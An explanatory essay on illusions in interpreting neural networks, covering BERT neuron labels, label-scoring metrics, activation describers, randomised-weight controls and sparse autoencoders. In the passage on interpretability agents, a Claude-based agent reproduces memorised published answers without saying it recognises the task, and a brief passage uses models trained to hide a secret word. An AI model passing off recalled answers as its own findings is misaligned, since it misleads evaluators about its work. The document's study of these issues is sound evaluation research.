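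Douglass traced another illusion to irregularities in the lens of the eye, which make rays spread out from a star and faint dark rays spread out from a black spot. People don't normally notice the dark rays, but Douglass found that they stand out when a small round piece of paper in front of the eye blocks all the light except at the rim of the pupil. He thought they explained the canals that radiated from the oases, and he saw rays on a blank globe too. According to Douglass, someone searching for small markings at the limit of vision is more likely to see the rays "the more care, patience and industry he uses", which fits what Evans and Maunder found with their best draughtsmen.

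If the illusory ring comes from something all eyes share, observers should see it in the same place. The directions of the illusory rays should vary from person to person, because they depend on flaws in the lens of each observer's eye. Douglass reported that the radiating canals in different drawings partly agreed but often disagreed, and that anyone who tried to compile a consistent map from many drawings would find them puzzling. Lowell had claimed that the Flagstaff drawings, many of which Douglass had made, did agree.

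Douglass mostly studied one person's eyesight and gave no counts, so he could show that such illusions exist but not how many of the canals they produced. He was still sure that Mars had a complicated network of markings of some sort, and he believed that the dark areas were vegetation.

### Clinicians and fingerprint examiners

Later psychologists found shared errors unrelated to the limits of eyesight. The best-known early study of them is *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations* (1967), by Loren and Jean Chapman. Clinical psychologists at the time often asked patients to draw a person, and many believed that details of the drawing revealed the patient's problems, for instance that suspicious patients drew peculiar eyes. Controlled studies had mostly failed to find these links, but clinicians kept reporting them from their own practice.

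The Chapmans asked clinicians which links they had seen between symptoms and details in drawings. They then showed 45 drawings to students with no clinical training. Each drawing came with statements about the symptoms of the person who had supposedly made it, and the Chapmans had arranged the pairs so that no detail was correlated with any symptom. The students reported much the same links as the clinicians, probably because they relied on ordinary associations, such as the one between suspicion and watchful eyes. In further experiments, students still reported the links even when the Chapmans had paired the drawings and symptoms so that the true relationship ran the other way.

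The clinicians only answered questions about their experience, while the students looked at the rigged drawings. The case against the clinicians is therefore indirect, but it is strong because people who had never met a patient gave the same answers. In 1969 the Chapmans published a similar study of an inkblot test. Most of the 32 clinicians they questioned named signs that seemed natural but research had not supported, and few mentioned the less obvious signs that had some support. Students made the same errors and missed real links that the Chapmans had built into the material. Stephen Golding and Leonard Rorer found the illusion again in 1972 and had only limited success in training people out of it.

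Fingerprint examiners have much better evidence than a patient's drawing, and long training in comparing prints. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested five of them in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006). Each examiner unknowingly received a pair of prints that he or she had judged to be a match in a real case about five years earlier. They were told that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but that they should ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now decided that the prints did not match, a fourth said there was not enough information to decide, and only one gave the same answer as before.

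The sample was only five people, and the story was highly suggestive. It also isn't clear how often examiners change their minds without a story. Dror and Charlton tested this in a second study, where six examiners each re-judged eight pairs from their own past cases. With misleading context, such as a report that the suspect had confessed, they changed 4 of 24 decisions. Without it, they changed 2 of 24. The difference is too small to show much about the effect of context, but the experts did sometimes reverse themselves without any prompting.

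A larger experiment found no effect on decisions. In 2008, Lucinda Hall and Emma Player gave 70 fingerprint experts in London the same poor-quality print, and told some that it came from a murder and others that it came from a forgery. The two groups reached similar conclusions, although many who read about the murder felt it had affected them. The experts knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. Also, a report of a murder doesn't suggest an answer the way a known mismatch does. After the Madrid error, the FBI changed its procedure so that examiners record the details of a crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's.

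## Experiments on people and language models that label features

In 2021 researchers at Google tested whether they themselves saw patterns in unrelated sentences. They were studying BERT, a language model Google had released in 2018, and one of its neurons had made them doubt their own labels.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 164,000 questions from the website Quora through the model and read the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. These were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, so "song titles" seemed a good label. But when they used sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from novels, somebody took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie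 out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each collection suggested a clear but different label for the same neuron.

To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences. Each set held either the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, or random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

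| The ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

At least one person saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. Individual annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set on average.

The likelihood ratio used for the Greenwich schoolboys can be applied here too. Two annotators agreed on a pattern nearly six times as often for neurons as for random sentences (0.80 / 0.14), so their agreement is fair evidence that a neuron's sentences have something in common. But they agreed about as often for random directions as for neurons (0.80 / 0.82), so their agreement is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

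Most of the patterns were therefore real patterns in the sentences, and the mistake was to treat them as the meaning of the neuron. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to lie close together and share a topic. Different collections of text fill different regions of activation space, so these groups of sentences change with the collection. An unrepresentative sample had misled the observers of Mercury in a similar way. One Quora question about a rap lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual tenth of the sentences.

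For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and words that Bolukbasi and colleagues checked, though, the word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's direction in all four of their text collections. They recommend testing a label on several collections before believing it.

### Ten passages out of a thousand

As the Arabic-script feature showed, the strongest activations can be unrepresentative even within one collection. Imagine running a million passages through a model and finding a feature that is active on 1,000 of them. The top ten all report verdicts in criminal trials, so the researcher labels it "criminal verdicts". Reading all 1,000 gives a different picture:

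| Activation | Passages | About criminal verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| Medium | 260 | 78 (30%) |
| Weak | 700 | 35 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 151 (15%) |

Most of the others report exam results, diagnoses or election counts, so "the outcome of something people were waiting for" would be a better label. One way to compare labels is to divide the number of passages that both fit the label and activate the feature by the number that do either. Suppose the million passages include 200 about criminal verdicts and 1,200 about awaited outcomes, of which 900 activate the feature. The scores are then

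criminal verdicts: 151 / (1,000 + 200 − 151) ≈ 0.14

awaited outcomes: 900 / (1,000 + 1,200 − 900) ≈ 0.69

If all the passages are in English, the useless label "English text" scores 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.001. But all three labels fit each of the top ten passages, so a test on those ten would give them the same score.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran two checks on 18 such measures, one that removes some of the inputs a label should cover and one that adds wrong inputs. A sound measure should give a lower score both times, but only five did, including the overlap used above and ordinary correlation. Testing labels only on strongly activating inputs failed the checks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests having software write new passages to test whether a label correctly predicts the activation.

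Researchers still use weaker tests. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), annotators saw 60 labels next to high-activation examples and rated how faithful each label was to its examples. The average was 4.46 out of 5. The label "criminal verdicts" would have done well on that test. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated how plausible the labels of 40 features were without seeing the automatic scores. One agreed with the software about whether the label passed for 38 features, and the other for 37. Hiding the scores was a good precaution, but a plausible label can still be wrong.

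*C²R* (2026) used prediction as a harder test. Three people wrote labels for 30 features and used them to predict activations, as a language model normally does. The model, GPT-5-mini, made the same prediction as the people 97.3% of the time, and the correlation between their scores was 0.74. That supports using a model in place of human readers, but the comparison would not reveal a mistake that people and models share.

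### What people do with interpretability tools

Data scientists might be harder to mislead than someone who has little more than ten sentences to judge from, because they can explore their data and usually know what it should look like. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each also got charts from one of two popular tools, showing how much inputs such as age contributed to the predictions.

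The experimenters had built six common problems into the data and the questions. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt about the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

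In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw scrambled charts in which the least important inputs appeared most important. This group rated the scrambled explanations about as reasonable as the other group rated the real ones, and rated the model about as ready for use. But they were clearly less confident that the model itself was reasonable, so the scrambling did not go entirely unnoticed.

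Accurate information can still lead people to trust a bad model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, asked 83 people recruited online to judge whether eight candidates would pass the American bar exam. The participants also saw the predictions of a model that predicted Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Those who saw the most supporting detail, which was correct but didn't help them judge the model, agreed with it 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other participants. No participant fully worked out the rule behind the predictions.

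In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how accurate the explanations were. Their 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs. They were shown highlighting that was supposed to mark the part of a graph the AI relied on, and it overlapped the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants predicted worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance.

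Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Label scores, which also rely on prediction, could mislead in the same way, because a reader can predict correctly from a wrong idea that correlates with the right one. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised 128 participants' ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, but such ratings can be unrelated to accuracy, so it is unclear whether the participants understood more.

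Several experiments have looked for confirmation bias. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosing themselves with an AI's help became more confident when its diagnosis matched theirs, but barely less confident when it differed. Many still switched to the AI's diagnosis, so they deferred to it as well as favouring their own view. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Both experiments concerned advice, not labels for features. Bauer et al. (2023) studied explanations that show which inputs mattered, and found that users' misconceptions could persist despite them and even build up.

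Part of the problem may be what people pay attention to. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people look more closely at an explanation when it surprises them. An interpretability researcher who does the same will examine an odd label but accept an expected one with little checking.

These biases are not always large. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) varied the order in which people saw correct and wrong explanations, and found only a small effect on how much they agreed with the model. People can also do well when a tool lets them experiment. In the small study *From Attribution to Action* (2026), most participants worked out why an image classifier was making mistakes and corrected it by turning its components up or down. In one task, the cause was misleading text in a picture. One participant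 fixed that fault after four attempts without ever identifying it, so a successful repair does not prove that the person understood the problem.

### Language models that describe activations

Language models now do much of the reading of network internals, and explanations can affect their answers as they do people's. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked two models to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without a written explanation. Over 2,730 judgments, the explanations raised the models' stated confidence but did not make them more accurate on any of five tasks. An explanation written for a different forecast raised confidence about as much as the matching one.

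A newer kind of machine reader, the activation describer, is a language model that receives another model's activations instead of passages and answers questions about them in words. Suppose the other model, called the target, has just processed a sentence about the United States, and the describer correctly gives the currency as the dollar. The target may have retrieved that fact, which would make the answer informative. But the activations may have carried only the words "United States", and the describer may have supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

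In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) set out to separate these possibilities. They use "privileged information" to mean something that can be learned from a model's insides but not from its text. They began with six sets of factual questions that earlier researchers had used to test describers. With Llama 3, a trained describer got 64% right and an untrained one got 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 that saw only the text and the question also got 64%. A describer can therefore do well on these questions without revealing anything about the target.

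Next they trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. The ordinary model did about as well as the trained describer on most of the question sets. So describers could work by recovering the text, though this doesn't prove that they do.

The hardest test used invented people. The experimenters taught facts about them, such as their home country and favourite food, to the target but not to the describer. The trained describer got the country right 72% of the time when the facts fitted what a person's name suggested, but only 3% of the time when the experimenters shuffled the facts among the names. After the shuffle, its answers fitted the original facts better than those the target had learned. The Chapmans' students made much the same error. With made-up names and made-up answers, both describers scored zero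 on all six questions, although the target had learned the facts.

Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, training the describer but not the target on the made-up facts. A faithful describer should have scored zero, since the target did not contain those facts, but the scores ranged from 12% to 50%. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but those would not have come from the target either.

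This evidence may not justify rejecting describers altogether. The models had only about 8 billion weights. In a related test where both models had learned the facts, a probe trained on the target's activations scored only 18% to 38%, so the facts may have been hard for any method to read from those activations. Li and colleagues still consider describers promising.

Describers have changed since then. A natural language autoencoder, introduced in 2026, works rather like a sparse autoencoder with an English sentence in the middle. One model turns an activation h into text and another turns the text back into an activation. Training maximises

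cos(reconstruct(describe(h)), h)

which equals 1 when the rebuilt activation points in exactly the same direction as the original. As *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains, nothing in this objective forces the text to be true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the text identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

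Describers have done better in some other tests. Researchers can train a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, then check whether a describer names the word. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describers that had never encountered models trained this way named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. The text did not contain the word, but a describer might guess it from the hints, so the fair comparison is with a reader who sees only the hints.

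In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the difference between the altered model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. If both models read the same text, the subtraction should cancel much of what the text contributes, so this is a better answer to the objection that describers only repeat the text.

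People who build describers acknowledge the problem. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that these systems make things up and give vague answers, and they have released tests for both. *Activation Oracles* (2025) includes an informal check in which a model described a film and got three of 14 details wrong. A describer reading the model's activations flagged three statements as doubtful, two of them correctly, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes scoring a description by what a reader can predict from it without the original text, and separately checking whether the text supports each claim.

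### Agents that may already know the answer

Automated agents also run their own experiments. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, and tested it on six circuits for which people had already published analyses. In the best-known task, GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent received a list of the components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It made about 14 tool calls per component, including experiments, and GPT-5 compared its conclusions with the published ones.

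The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that read one fixed batch of results and ran no further experiments. When the researchers then asked Claude about the "Mary" circuit without giving it any data, it listed the components by number and gave their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

This would have been easy to miss, because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, had mostly used different words from the original paper, and had still made mistakes. The agent was in much the same position as the astronomers who knew Schiaparelli's maps before they looked for canals.

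To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced its experimental results with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's accuracy hardly changed until α passed 0.7 and then fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the fall, so the agent was using the data. Its success with results that were more than half noise could mean that it remembered the answer or could still make out the real pattern.

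The published answers were not always right either. One paper had called a component of a small model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 other texts, the component attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A grader who assumes the published answer is right will mark an agent down for noticing such an error, just as a grader in 1950 would have marked down a student who correctly counted 46 human chromosomes.

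*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an agent called HYVE that has to form a hypothesis about a component's role before it sees the list of possible roles. It then writes down which result would refute the hypothesis, intervenes on the component and tries again if the hypothesis fails. Withholding the list stops the agent from choosing the nearest category, but it can't remove what the underlying model learned in training.

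Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no published answer for comparison. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. They used this to score how well an agent grouped the heads, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the "Mary" circuit, random groups scored −0.28, the published groups 0.21 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The score depends only on the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still mislabel them.

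## Running the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing

A label can look right because of the text it came from, or because its reader already had an answer in mind. To find out how much a finding depends on what a network learned in training, researchers can replace the trained weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis. If the finding is still there, the learned weights aren't needed to explain it. Wood used the same logic when he removed the prism at Nancy.

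Such a repeat is a randomised control. It doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, which makes it useful for large networks.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

The most famous control of this kind used a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe it in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, and Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* describes a poster about it at the Human Brain Mapping conference in June 2009. While scanning the salmon's brain, the researchers showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations over about six minutes and asked it to judge what each person was feeling.

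A functional MRI scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks called voxels, about 130,000 in a typical scan. For each voxel, software tests whether the signal was higher during the photographs than the rests between them. Bennett and colleagues used a common threshold, p < 0.001, which a voxel with no real response has a one in a thousand chance of passing. They found an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

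Bennett recalled, in a blog post that Stanford Law School quotes, that he first ran the fish data through his usual software in early 2008, while working on a colleague's talk about false positives, and couldn't believe what he saw.

The active voxels came from the number of tests. If m voxels have no real response, and each has a probability α of passing anyway, then

expected false positives = m × α = 130,000 × 0.001 = 130

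If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)^m, which is about 63% for 1,000 voxels and practically 100% for 130,000. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Real voxels are not independent, partly because the software smooths the image, so false positives tend to come in clumps, and a clump looks like an active region of the brain.

The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false positive by the number of tests. To keep that risk at 5%, each voxel would have to reach p < 0.05 / 130,000, or about 0.0000004. This is too strict for voxels that vary together and would hide real effects. Bennett and colleagues instead used one method that allows for the smoothness of the image and another that limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Neither method found any active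 voxels in the salmon, even when they relaxed the limits from 5% to 25%.

All the major brain-imaging packages included corrections for multiple comparisons. Yet 143 of the 490 studies that Bennett and colleagues checked in five journals had not used one. Bennett and colleagues also complained that some researchers chose which comparisons to correct based on the results. The physicists who looked for faults only when the A₂ dip was missing made a similar mistake.

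An interpretability researcher can easily run as many tests as a brain-imaging researcher. Suppose someone tests each of the 73,728 entries in an SAE for greater activity on deceptive text, with a threshold of p < 0.001. If none of the entries had anything to do with deception, about 74 would still pass by chance, and some of those would probably be active on passages that suggest a plausible label.

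Correcting for multiple comparisons removes findings that come from noise, but a network with random weights does not produce pure noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test on a BERT model with entirely random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Many of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, but according to the paper, a correction should remove those results. However, a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance from the random model's activations. It could do so because a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb" whatever the weights are.

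### Saliency maps from random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this control well known in interpretability with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which applied it to several kinds of saliency map. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values layer by layer, starting from the output, until no learned weights remained. At each step they made new maps and compared them with the originals.

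When the network's layers were randomized, the plain gradient map, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would affect the score, changed substantially, as it should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every layer was random. Its maps of a bird had looked convincing because they traced the bird's outline. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces a similar picture without a network.

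Some maps changed in ways that a viewer could miss. One method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In images of handwritten digits the background is zero, so the product is zero there no matter what the network has learned, and the map always has the shape of the digit. Random weights scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but someone looking only at the shape could easily have accepted the map.

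Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later showed, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that the control gives noisy maps better scores. A method scores well if its maps before and after randomisation are dissimilar. A method that ignored the network and coloured pixels at random would therefore get an excellent score, because any two of its maps would be very dissimilar. Gradient maps are noisy, which probably helped them pass.

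Binder and colleagues also objected that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the upper layers can't either, whether trained or random, so an accurate map would leave the grass blank in both cases. This objection doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the lower layers were random too. But it beat the plain gradient on a different test, in which Binder and colleagues blurred the parts of the image that each map marked as important and measured the effect on the network's output.

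*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) helps explain the conflict. It found that the result of the control depends on the task. When a photograph contains only one object, the object's outline looks much like a correct explanation. The paper trained networks to classify one object in images containing two. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the control. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network.

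Adebayo and colleagues therefore went too far in treating Guided Backpropagation as independent of the model. But they were right that, with ordinary photographs, a viewer can't tell from a Guided Backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything.

### Synthetic cats and real cats

A control can also compare a method's output with unrelated inputs instead of a random network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Don't trust your eyes* for feature visualisations, synthetic images that supposedly show what a unit responds to. Software starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. If the image for a "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

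Geirhos and colleagues tested the output units of Inception-V1, an image classifier, because each of these units stands for a known class. For every layer, they measured how closely the activations for the synthetic image matched those for photographs of its class. They scaled the score so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a pizza as to the synthetic cat. It rose only in the last third.

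Some difference is harmless in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures. But the low scores continued into layers that researchers had described as detecting parts of objects. The synthetic image seems to activate the "cat" unit largely through a different path through the network.

Geirhos and colleagues also built a network in which the two routes were completely separate. They could make its visualisations show any picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody would build such a network by accident, but it proves that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

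### Labels for random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the control on SAEs. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model in Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The versions differed in what was done to the learned weights and to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

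| Version of the model | What it had learned | Same vector each time a token appears? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Everything | Yes |
| Random layers, original embeddings | Embeddings only | Yes |
| Random layers and embeddings | Nothing | Yes |
| Before the first training step | Nothing | Yes |
| Trained, but with noise as input | Everything | No |

For each SAE, Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, labeled 100 features and then used the labels in the fuzzing test. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

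In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, so removing everything the model had learned made little difference. Scores stayed near 0.5 only in the version with noise as input, where removing the consistent link between a token and its vector made the labels useless. These low scores also show that the scoring method did not give high scores to everything.

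The result was weaker in small models. In the 70-million-weight Pythia, random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. The scores were less useful for telling trained from random in bigger models, which is awkward because those are the models people mostly want to interpret.

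A random network can produce good labels because it preserves much of the structure of the text. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most numbers in z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same and mostly zeros, so an SAE can still find it. If "river" enters the network as the same vector each time, it will usually leave a random layer as a recognisable vector. The SAE can give it an entry, the labelling model can write "the word river", and the scoring model can use that label almost perfectly. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations look sparser than the input. They did not settle which effect matters more in language models.

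The label "the word river" is correct for the random network. As Heap and colleagues say, an SAE may be describing a simple computation that even a random network performs. It would be a mistake to treat the label as evidence that the network learned something.

They did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activate a feature. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of a feature's total activation that fall on each token, the entropy is

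H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A feature active only on "river" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. So training produced features that aren't tied to single words, but the average label score did not reflect this. The version with noise as input also had high entropy throughout, so high entropy doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstract idea.

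The control may give a different result when the input does not already contain what the researcher is looking for. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing models, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, has no token of its own, so a random network can't simply copy it from the input.

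### A significance test against random networks

If a trained network scores 0.80 and a random one scores 0.76, someone has to decide whether the difference means anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on B random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The formula adds 1 to both counts because it treats the trained network as one more draw. If training had made no difference, that network would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when none of them does as well as the trained one. This minimum is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

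Twenty random networks are enough for one test at the usual 0.05 threshold, but not for many tests. Testing each of the 12 layers in BERT's standard version with a Bonferroni correction requires p < 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004, and so at least 240 random networks. That many is practical for probes. SAEs take more compute, because each random network needs its own. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each of theirs, so twenty more would take ten days.

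*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat the probes on random networks at any layer. The gap widened in later layers, so BERT may well have learned something about sentiment that this experiment was too weak to confirm. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on random networks only in the middle layers.

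The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. In the random networks, only the layers above the trained embeddings were random. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this figure to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers clearly beat the random ones, but most of the location information was already in the embeddings, and a comparison with guessing would have attributed all of it to the layers.

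What the test measures depends on which parts of the network are randomised. A comparison with random layers above trained embeddings measures what the trained layers add, whereas a comparison with a partly trained network would measure what the rest of training adds. A researcher who reports only that a result "beat a random baseline" leaves out the most important detail, which is what was randomised.

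Passing is also "a low bar", in the paper's words. A small p-value shows that training improved the score, but not that the label is right. For example, the feature labeled "criminal verdicts" is active on many kinds of awaited news. A random network probably wouldn't contain a similar feature, so the label could pass easily despite being wrong. The test also can't distinguish between two different explanations that both fit the trained network.

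### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE, either the encoder, which determines when each entry is active, or the decoder, which holds the entries' directions. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they did the same with the encoder's directions. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, they allowed the decoder's directions to change during training, but kept the cosine between each direction and its random starting point at 0.8 or more (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle).

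They measured interpretability by how accurately GPT-4o-mini could use a label to pick out the passages where an entry was active. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best baseline 0.87. The table gives their other results for one common SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
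| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Sparse probing takes the single entry that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews and measures how accurately it classifies them. In causal editing, an experimenter changes some entries to try to make the language model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

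Korznikov and colleagues conclude in their summary that the baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs on both. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched trained SAEs on every measure. They made 30 comparisons on each measure, across different layers, models and designs. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Training clearly helps, but a label score of 0.90 is much less impressive when a heavily restricted SAE can get 0.87.

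The soft-frozen baseline was also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

with some other direction at right angles to the start. In this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen entry has practically no chance of reaching any particular feature exactly. That is true, but the entry can learn to point a good part of the way there, and its encoder is free to learn as well.

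The frozen encoder is a harder test, because each entry responds to a random direction and can learn little more than how strong a response must be to count as active. About 30% of its entries still had label scores above 0.7. This fits the patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found along random directions in BERT, which, like Gemma, had been trained.

Sparse probing raises another form of the multiple comparisons problem. With 73,728 random directions to choose from, some will partly line up with almost any concept by chance. A correction for multiple comparisons wouldn't remove these directions, because they really do predict the concept, but predicting a concept doesn't show that the SAE discovered it.

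The editing scores have a different weakness. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts unchanged. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Their similarity mainly shows that none of the SAEs were much use for editing.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Some features may still be good even if the measure used to evaluate them can't tell good features from bad ones.

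### Planting the features

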